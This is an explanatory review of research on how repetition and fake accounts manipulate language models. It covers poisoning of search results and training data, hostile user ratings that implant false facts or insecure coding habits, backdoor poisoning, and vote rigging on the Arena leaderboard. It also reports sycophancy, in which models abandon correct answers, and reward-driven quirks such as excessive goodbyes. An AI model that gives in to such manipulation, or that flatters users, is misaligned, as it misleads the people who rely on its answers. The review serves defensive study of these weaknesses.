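In the headline experiments, repetition raised ratings by less than a fifth of a point on a six-point scale. That is a small shift for any one rater, but raters who have seen the same claim several times share it, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove it. None of these experiments had people rate a chatbot's answers, and the size of the effect on such ratings is unknown.

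### Repeated text in a prompt

Unlike someone scrolling past headlines, a language model can have all the reports in its input at once, with the sources named. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from four developers. Each model received two small tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and had to choose between the two answers. The people, companies and places were fictional, so the models could not draw on anything they had learned in training.

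Schuster and colleagues measured how far naming the sources changed the answer:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

If a model gave answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when A came from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency was 20 percentage points. Every prompt appeared in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first table. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

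The next test set one government agency against social media users, in three arrangements. The figures give the average change from the case with one user and no repetition:

| Support for the social media answer | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate but identical table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

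Printing the table twice made every model favour the social media answer, even though both copies named the same user. When a second user was added without repeating the table, the models still preferred the government's answer. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving no weight to the second copy and some to the second user. The models favoured the repeated table even when it had no named source.

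Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. They got better results by training a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences among sources.

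The setting was artificial because the models chose a letter without reasoning first. It isolated the influence of repeated text cleanly, but it can't show how often this influence would determine an answer in ordinary use.

### Judges that count reprints

Metales and colleagues, whose measurements of copied news came up earlier, put the question in a form closer to fact-checking. A language model acting as judge read one or more news reports and said whether a claim was true. The most telling claims were 80 lies about invented people, which the judges could assess only from the reports. The table gives the percentage of these lies that each judge accepted:

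| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three reports worded differently | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

Accepting a lie after one report can be reasonable, because a single news report is fair evidence of a stranger's birthplace. The judges accepted truths about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies. The error is accepting more lies after three copies of a report than after one. This increase was very large for Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models that Metales and colleagues ran on their own computers. With phi4, 55 of the 80 lies went from rejected to accepted and none went the other way. The effect remained when the judges could answer "unsure", with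 phi4 accepting 33% of lies after one report and 96% after three copies.

For these two judges, the number of outlets mattered as well as the amount of text. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 was also among Schuster and colleagues' 13 models, all of which were influenced by the repetition when one user's table was printed twice. Repetition from one source can therefore sway a model in one task but not in another. Choosing between two conflicting tables is a different task from accepting or rejecting one claim, so results from one are a poor guide to results from the other.

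Ten copies of a lie persuaded the two small judges less often than three copies did. Part of this drop has explanations other than growing suspicion. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer lies when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports, so the length of the prompt may explain its result. Length did not have this effect on phi4, but some of its answers broke off before reaching a verdict and were counted as rejections. Excluding those answers raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%. Either way, ten copies were still much more persuasive than one report.

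Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a single report 93% of the time, so repetition could raise that rate by at most seven percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not accept claims significantly more often when given three copies of a report instead of one, but it accepted every false claim when three outlets worded the report differently. Different wording may make reports look more like separate reporting, but a program can rewrite an article in seconds.

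The note describing the reports as reprints of one wire story had little effect on the small judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to it too strongly. If three copies count as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of claims, as it did after one report, but it accepted none of the lies and none of the truths about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. A judge that does this is safe against copied lies, but anyone who can attach such a note to a report can also make it reject true news.

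Prior knowledge offers some protection. When the lies contradicted facts that the judges probably knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate from 7% with no report to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. The judges rejected true updates to known facts nearly as often, so this protection also makes them miss real changes.

### Recognising a shared origin and acting on it

More recent models can respond very differently to copies and separate evidence when the prompt states where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios in which observers record evidence and messengers pass it on. They changed one feature of a scenario at a time and measured how much the share of choices for one answer shifted. With Qwen3.5-27B, the shifts were roughly what a rational reader's would be: 2 points when a report was repeated, 5.7 when a second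 messenger relayed the same evidence, and 58.7 when the second messenger instead relayed a separate observation.

How much a language model responds to the independence of evidence can vary between situations, and a single score for "resistance to repetition" would hide that variation. In the same comparison between shared and separate evidence, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence shifted its choices by only 0.7 points.

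Zhang, Jiang and Lu also found that a model may recognise a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the observer with the better track record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two observers' records changed none of its choices. The same swap reversed every choice GPT-6 Sol made. Qwen's result resembles that of the readers who said separate sources were more believable but then gave a repeated source most of the same credit. Asking a model whether copies count as confirmation tests its knowledge of the principle, so a developer has to measure its decisions separately.

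Repetition can also waste a model's effort without changing its belief. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, gave models claims with supporting studies arranged in a network, where several paths could lead to one study. They first showed the paths directly and asked how probable the claim was:

| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, one path each |
|---|---|---|---|
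| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B treated five paths to one study almost like five separate studies. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became slightly less confident with more paths to the same study and more confident with more studies. Although Qwen3-8B's confidence moved in a sensible direction, it wrongly reported five sources when there was only one.

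Wang and colleagues then let the models explore the network themselves for up to six steps. Adding redundant paths to one of two opposing studies increased the share of steps that each of the four models spent on evidence it had already seen, by between 6 and 39 percentage points. Training Qwen3-4B with a penalty for such revisits made it more accurate on the invented claims, but it also learned to stop after about two steps. When six studies were available, it reached about a third of them, compared with more than four fifths before the training.

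### A user who insists

When a user repeats an objection to a model's answer, the repetition adds evidence only if it comes with a new reason, such as a document the user has just checked. Otherwise, it is like pressing the same thumbs-up button again. Many models still abandon correct answers when a user disagrees, a failing that researchers call *factual sycophancy*.

The common explanation for sycophancy is that training on human ratings taught models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that much of it is a more general tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains. Revising is usually useful, but on this view models give too much weight to unsupported claims. They gave two recent models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added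 a claim supporting a wrong option to each question and varied who made the claim.

The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but did so far more often when the claims came from experts, reference works or search tools than when they came from users. When a user and a reliable-looking source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The models also adopted a source's answer more often when its stated record was more accurate. These results fit the idea that the models treat claims as evidence. The user's identity still mattered somewhat, since an unsupported claim from the user had more effect than the same claim from a neutral third party.

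Another test was meant to remove the model's motive to please the user. In some prompts, the model was told that the user would see its answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had a similar effect in both cases. This is evidence against the approval explanation, but it is limited because the model was also told in both cases that its score depended only on correctness. That instruction may have suppressed flattery even when the user would see the answer. Training on approval could also still be the reason models learned to give users' claims so much weight, since the test measured only their current behavior.

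Models that are less swayed by users also appear to be less open to evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a trustworthy source took the same position, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source was correcting it, so a model that kept its answer remained wrong. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt positions from either users or trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-weight models, and this made the models respond less to reliable corrections too.

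In these tests the user made the false claim only once, so the results cannot show how much a second or third assertion adds. Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables suggest that repetition itself might have an effect, but repeating a table in a prompt differs from arguing with a person. Making a model more stubborn in general does not make it handle insistence well, because it should still respond to the first statement and change its answer when the user offers something new, while largely ignoring the repeats.

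### Claims repeated in training text

A claim in training text can alter the model itself, not just its answer to one prompt. Ordinary training adjusts a language model to predict the next word, and every occurrence of a sentence counts as another example. The calculation doesn't account for where a sentence came from, so fifty copies of a wire story count fifty times unless someone removes the duplicates.

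Churina and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen 2.5 models on text with an increasing share of false claims. According to Metales and colleagues' summary, the number of beliefs that flipped rose sharply with that share. Churina and colleagues did not compare copies of one report with independent reports, so the result shows that the amount of false text matters, but not whether a model would learn any less from fifty copies of one article than from fifty separate articles.

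Repeating a false claim does not always make a model much more likely to learn it. In a learning simulation by Metales and colleagues, a small model learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it accepted each lie only once. But the procedure replayed accepted claims in later training, so the model could train several times on a lie it had accepted once. The simulation suggests that letting a false claim into the training set even once can cause most of the harm.

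### When one mention is enough

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most lies after one report. A similar weakness appears in *deep-research agents*, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. The agents made many different searches, but the same few user-written pages kept turning up for different questions on a topic.

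The researchers then simulated a planted comment. Without changing the live web, they altered the search results before the agent received them, adding about 13 words in praise of an invented product or business to the short extract from one page. The page appeared in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent, and when it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented name. One agent, Co-STORM, mentioned it in 31% of all runs. In a second version, the agents received whole Reddit threads in which the added text made up at most 4% of the words. When a page appeared, 30–53% of the reports still mentioned the name.

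In these tests, one comment reached many reports without anyone having to repeat it, because the agents kept returning to the same page. A reader who checked three reports on a topic could find the same recommendation in each, all from that comment. Running more searches does not protect against this if they lead back to one source.

The topic made a large difference. Once the page appeared, the agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 67–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The agents all used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, to write their reports. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial products without putting false text on the real web, but they could see what those products cited. On the same questions, 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep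 Research.

For a planted comment to have an effect, the system also has to select it. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, 10,000 questions three times each and traced which comments it used. The feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post. A lone, unnoticed comment would have a poor chance of being selected, but votes help make comments prominent, so someone with many accounts could improve its chances by using them to vote for it.

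## What repeated ratings do to a model trained on user feedback

A planted comment affects an answer only while search tools keep finding it. Ratings can have a more lasting effect because developers use them to change the model, which then answers everyone. In principle, one person who repeatedly approves the same false claim could change the answers other people get about it. Whether that works in practice depends on how developers process the ratings before training the model on them.

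### From the button to the training data

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who have opted out of training can still rate answers, and if they do, the feedback includes the entire conversation around the answer. To train on ratings, a developer typically reduces each one to a prompt, an answer and a label for approval or disapproval.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a dataset at Meta, whose chatbot lets users react to an answer with a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and whether the user gave it a heart. The listed contents do not include the user's identity.

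Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so an answer with a heart had about 110 times the weight of one without. When positive ratings are this scarce, persistent users have more influence. Someone who had given 1,000 hearts could account for 1% of the 100,000 positive examples.

Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot to give answers with high predicted scores. A developer can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the rated answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the main study of persistent raters, uses this second method.

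### How one rating moves the model

Most of their experiments used a method called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry approach needs a comparison between two. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For one rating, the loss is

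loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- f is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r measures how far training has changed the chance of the rated answer. It is the natural logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, so it is 0 if nothing has changed and 2.3 if the answer has become ten times as likely.
- z is the average of r over the answers the model would now give. Subtracting it means that an approved answer has to gain more than the model's answers have gained on average.
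- β sets how quickly the effect levels off. Hillel and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The total loss is the average loss over all ratings. Before training, r and z are both 0, so every rating has a loss of 0.5. If z stays at 0, making an approved answer ten times as likely lowers its loss to 0.443, and making it a hundred times as likely lowers it to 0.387. The second tenfold increase lowers the loss almost as much as the first, so training continues to push the answer's probability up nearly as strongly.

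A single rating's pull on r is the slope of this curve, β × σ × (1 − σ). Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this pull approaches zero as r − z becomes very large, whether positive or negative. They consider this useful because ratings that conflict sharply with everything else the model has learned are often mistakes. But with β at 0.1, the pull drops to half its initial strength only when an approved answer has become about 45 million times as likely as it was at the start. Since r starts at 0 for every answer, a hostile rating begins with the same pull as an honest one.

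If U ratings approve the same answer to the same prompt and D ratings disapprove of it, their pulls combine:

total pull = (U − D) × β × σ × (1 − σ)

With no thumbs-down, 200 thumbs-up therefore have 200 times the influence of one. As in the Bradley-Terry calculation, it makes no difference whether they came from one user or 200. The formula assumes that the developer weights both kinds of rating equally. When thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down, which also multiplies the influence of a user who repeatedly gives thumbs-up.

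### Two hundred ratings for an invented animal

Hillel and colleagues tested whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could teach a model a false fact. Their attacker could write prompts and rate answers, but could not write the answers. The attacker used prompts that led the model to state the falsehood some of the time, and approved the answers that stated it, because a user can't approve a statement the model never makes and approving one it always makes changes little.

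One of the falsehoods was that an animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 200 examples from the attacker and 1,800 ordinary ratings. They then asked the model to choose between a false and a true statement about the animal, with none of the attacker's instructions in the prompt.

| Condition | How often the model chose the false statement |
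|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Attacker rates answers | 51% |
| Attacker rates answers, with prompts closer to the later question | 65% |
| Attacker writes the training examples directly | 97% |

By a rough calculation, each rating had only a small effect. Going from 5% to 65% is a shift of 3.56 in log-odds, or 0.018 per rating if all 200 contributed equally. At that rate, one rating would have moved the model from 5.0% to 5.1%, and 100 would have moved it to 24%. These figures are only illustrative because the 5% is an average over many questions, but a developer inspecting the ratings one by one would have little reason to think any of them mattered.

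The last row of the table resembles the attacks in earlier research. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tests whether corrupted preference data can make models insert chosen content or behave worse in general. According to Hillel and colleagues, such studies typically let the attacker control both the prompt and the answer. Taking away control of the answer lowered the success rate from 97% to 65% at best, so the restriction protects the model somewhat, but much less than a developer might hope.

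A model that had simply become unsure would choose the false one of two options half the time, so the 51% shows that the ratings removed the model's preference for the truth, but not that the model had begun to favour the false claim. The 65% is better evidence for that.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, close to its level before training. A developer who checked only general abilities before releasing the new version would probably have noticed nothing.

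### What the later version adds

A new version of *LLM Hypnosis*, presented in 2026 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, includes open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. The results there are much weaker for invented facts. After training on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10–40% of them hostile, the model returned to its original kind of answer when asked what a wag was, and the same happened with false financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the model repeated false claims in 16% of its answers. That took 5,000 hostile ratings, compared with 200 in the multiple-choice test.

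Insecure code was an exception. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace its knowledge. If so, the danger is greatest where the bad answer is already plausible, as with careless code or flattery.

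The later version also tests direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the false choice relative to the original model, and 5% for open-ended answers. Whether the 11% is a total or an increase, it is far below the 51% and 65% under KTO, so the figures don't support their description of the two effects as comparable. The weakness exists under both methods, but its size appears to depend heavily on the method.

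### Whether other users dilute one

A small share of hostile ratings can sway a model, so a popular product's millions of other raters may not offset one persistent rater, as developers might assume. Hillel and colleagues tested this assumption with false headlines about real subjects, such as a sudden rise in US unemployment to 10.4%. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and 80.7% of the time after training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which were hostile.

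The researchers then varied the numbers of hostile and ordinary ratings separately. A hundred hostile ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect, and with 250 to 1,000, the attack succeeded 75–87% of the time. When 10,000 ordinary ratings were added, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The study's first version reports 1,000 hostile ratings in that test, but the second describes a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100.

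Adding ordinary ratings does not weaken the push each hostile rating gives the model, even though the loss formula averages over all ratings, because training adjusts the model after each small batch. In the multiple-choice experiments, training went through the data once in batches of 33. If a developer adds 8,200 ordinary ratings to the original 2,000, the hostile share falls from 10% to 2%, but the number of adjustments rises from about 61 to about 309. Each adjustment contains a fifth as much hostile feedback, but there are five times as many adjustments, so each hostile rating still pushes the model once. Keeping the number of adjustments fixed, or making each one smaller, would weaken those pushes, but would also weaken the pushes from honest ratings.

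More ordinary ratings could still cancel the hostile ones if they opposed the false claims. In this experiment, they came from a public collection of rated answers on unrelated subjects, so nobody had voted against those claims. Hillel and colleagues attribute their result to this lack of opposition, since the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction and the ordinary ones push it in almost unrelated directions. Zephyr's developers had also already trained it on that collection, so it probably had less to learn from seeing the ratings again.

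The experiment therefore shows that a large volume of feedback does not by itself protect a model. It does not test whether honest ratings of the same claim would help, but the theory suggests they would. In the formula for the total pull, 200 hostile thumbs-up and 300 honest thumbs-down on the same answer leave a net pull of 100 away from the falsehood. Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly prove that, for two competing answers to one prompt, a KTO update with default weights favours the answer most raters prefer.

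Direct preference optimization gives no such guarantee, because the starting model has more influence on the result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, and β is 0.1. The fully trained model will still give answer B more often, by the formula of Ethayarajh and colleagues, if B was more than 58 times as likely as A before training. This influence can protect a model against a hostile majority, but it can also preserve an error most raters have noticed.

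Real users may not supply the opposing votes in time. Before the attack succeeds, the model states the falsehood mainly to the attacker, so other people have little chance to reject it. They can approve the correct answer when they ask about the subject, but nobody asks about a wag, and few people ask about an obscure company. Users also rarely rate answers. If they pressed thumbs-down as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, 200 opposing votes would require about 200,000 answers containing the claim, shown to people who could recognise it as false. Honest votes are therefore most likely to dilute attacks on popular subjects that people know well. An experiment could measure how much they help by mixing hostile and honest ratings of the same claim in different proportions.

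Research on training text also supports the idea that absolute numbers matter more than shares. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They planted documents designed to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew, and the same pattern held in smaller-scale training after the main phase. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger, so here too almost nothing in the data counteracts the planted material.

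### Between the experiment and a real product

Hillel and colleagues got their main results from one small model, with a script in place of the users, and did not attack a deployed product. They cross-checked the results on a second model of about the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B. Prompts alone also led GPT-5, a much stronger model, to state a chosen falsehood in 43% of attempts. The first step of the attack can therefore work on a large commercial model, but they did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so the later steps remain untested there.

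A reward model would add another obstacle for the attacker. KTO trains the chatbot on the exact text that the attacker approved. Meta instead used the hearts to train a reward model, which then scored the chatbot's new answers. A false claim would earn a higher score only if it had influenced the reward model and the chatbot then produced it in training. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. An isolated false claim might therefore have little effect on the reward model, but the model would also do little to discourage false claims made in a cheerful tone.

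OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case that happened by accident, which suggests that the problem can arise in ordinary conversations in a large product, without an attacker's unusual prompts. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant to encourage its playful style also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. As such mentions increased under that personality during training, however, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI then found many of these mentions in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5.

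The reward in that case came from OpenAI, not users, so the case doesn't show what one person could achieve. But it confirms that a reward in a narrow setting can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. It also shows how copying can amplify the change, because answers that training has already altered may become examples for the next model.

### When the ratings are honest

Feedback can distort a model even without an attacker, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

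A modest change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer a model is trained to prefer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and user approval a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If the weight on user approval rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. Every rating behind those scores may be a sincere endorsement from a different person, but the raters share a liking for agreement, and collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

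OpenAI's statements don't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The company published no weights, and it said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy. The evaluations it did run generally looked good, as did the general-knowledge scores of the models that Hillel and colleagues had corrupted.

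Meta's experiment with hearts gives a clearer picture of cause and effect, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They assigned real users to the versions at random:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users, compared with no weight | Helpfulness, compared with no weight | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
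| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting by ending the conversation, and the version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The hearts expressed real approval from thousands of separate users, but the model learned to produce something that merely accompanied that approval.

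Preferring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, may not be enough to avoid this. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. A user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers they gave hearts to. But that link existed before anyone trained a model to collect hearts, so it could not guarantee that the extra hearts a model got for extra goodbyes would also be linked to continued use.

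The smaller gain in hearts is also less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues treated every message as an independent trial even though the same user can send many. If correlation between the same user's reactions raised the variance by more than about 17%, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant. Under Kish's correction, five messages per user with a correlation of 0.05 would be enough. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were more than eight times as large.

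### What developers disclose about filtering

Han and colleagues found that their reward model penalised justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. They tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. In the end they did no major filtering, kept the adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them. That reward can penalise answers it classifies as unsafe, but it was not designed to detect when one person has praised the same harmless-looking error hundreds of times.

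According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also used an opposing reward to reduce sycophancy, scoring answers for it and using the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. This method works for a fault that the developer already knows about and can measure, but it would not help against a false claim that nobody has thought to look for.

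According to the same document, OpenAI filters its training data for quality, personal information and harmful content. These filters check what the data contains, but recognising repeated approval requires knowing where ratings come from. OpenAI also keeps training the system that assigns each request to a model, using signals such as how often users switch models and which responses they prefer. Companies may well have defences they don't publish, since describing them would help attackers. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate such defences.

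Filtering can also cause problems. When training Composer, Jackson and colleagues at first threw out examples in which the model had sent an invalid command to a software tool. Composer then began to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. The developers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. They also test each new version before release, which can catch a general decline in its coding but not every narrow change.

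Privacy protection can also make repetition harder to detect. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. After that, 300 ratings from one person can look like ratings from 300 people. A developer who wants to limit each user's influence therefore has to count the ratings before removing the IDs. Even then, the count is per account, and one person may have several accounts.

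## Fake accounts and manufactured majorities

A system can't count how many people agree if it can't tie accounts to people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why this problem is hard to solve.

Douceur, whose paper introduced the term *Sybil attack*, was writing about networks that keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single faulty computer can destroy it. That protection disappears if the several computers are really one computer using several names. Douceur therefore separates entities (the actual computers) from identities (the names they present). Members of the network can judge whether two identities belong to two entities only from the messages they receive from one another.

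Without a trusted authority, a member has two options. It can set a task that one entity could not do twice at once, such as a hard computational puzzle, or it can let the identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur proves that both have gaps:

- An attacker with as much computing power as 50 of the weakest members can pass as 50 identities.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect identities without limit.
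- If ten vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, that yields 100 identities.

Closing these gaps would require members to have nearly equal resources and to all test every identity at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large network. The alternative is an authority that vouches for identities, and many systems depend on one implicitly. A website that asks for a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies not to give one customer thousands of numbers. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but Douceur offers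 no method to ensure that the authority gives each entity only one identity.

Bara's proof about copies and corroboration concerns the content of reports, while Douceur's concerns their senders. A rating system with no outside information about the content or the senders can only count the reports.

### What fake accounts are for

People who run fake accounts may want to raise an item, such as a product or a post, or lower a rival, which works just as well where only relative position matters. They may also want to make a view look common, which is aimed more at readers than at a ranking formula. Excluding fake accounts from rankings may not stop this if their comments and votes remain visible. Some systems also give attackers a reason to fake disagreement. Community Notes on X relies on approval from people who usually disagree, so an attacker needs accounts that appear to belong to both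 camps.

Persuading readers may not take many accounts. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, one person's repetition worked about as well as three people's. Software that counts accounts is harder to manipulate this way, because it responds only when the repetition comes from different accounts.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena's leaderboard of AI models, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the best-studied target. It fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes at once, so a vote can change the position of a model that took no part in the contest. The scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests. Suppose models T and M have split their contests evenly, rival R has beaten M in 60 contests out of 100, and T has never met R. The best-fitting scores put T level with M, and both 70 points below R. If someone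 adds 21 votes for M over R, M leads R by 61 wins to 60, and both M and T move above R.

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a voter who wants to favour one model first has to recognise it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this is easy. Asking a model for its name often works, but the site discards votes when an answer gives the name away. The researchers instead collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on their wording. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell a given model from the others with more than 95% accuracy in most cases.

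They then simulated an attacker who recognises the target 95% of the time, using a record of about 1.7 million real votes. The table shows how many votes it took to make neighbouring models at the top swap places:

| Models, with the votes each already had | Votes needed to lower the higher model | Votes needed to raise the lower model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (14,514) and 2nd (20,071) | 557 | 696 |
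| 2nd (20,071) and 3rd (77,509) | 454 | 903 |
| 3rd (77,509) and 4th (19,307) | 3,125 | 1,236 |
| 4th (19,307) and 5th (47,703) | 163 | 322 |

Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, which is true of six of these eight moves. In every pair, the model that already had fewer votes took fewer new ones to move, whether up or down. Models near the bottom also tend to have fewer votes. Lifting the 129th model four places took 381 new votes, compared with 3,127 for the fifth.

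These figures leave out most of the prompts the attacker had to submit. With about 130 models paired at random, a given model appears in roughly one contest in 65, and the simulated attacker skipped the rest. Each of the eight moves in the table took between 10,000 and 196,000 prompts, which would leave much more suspicious activity to detect than a thousand votes would.

### Using every contest

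Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced that wasted effort by exploiting the indirect effect of votes. Their simulated attacker identifies both models in every contest and casts whichever vote most helps the target, even if the target is absent. In one demonstration, adding about 27,000 such votes to 1.7 million real ones raised the model Phi-3-small by 15 places, compared with one place for the same number of ordinary votes. Because the 27,000 includes every contest the attacker voted in, the comparable figure in Huang and colleagues' simulation is the number of prompts, not the number of votes.

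In a broader test with six models, an attacker's 20,000 votes raised the target by an average of about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only if the target appeared. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place, but those votes enlarged the existing record by less than 7%.

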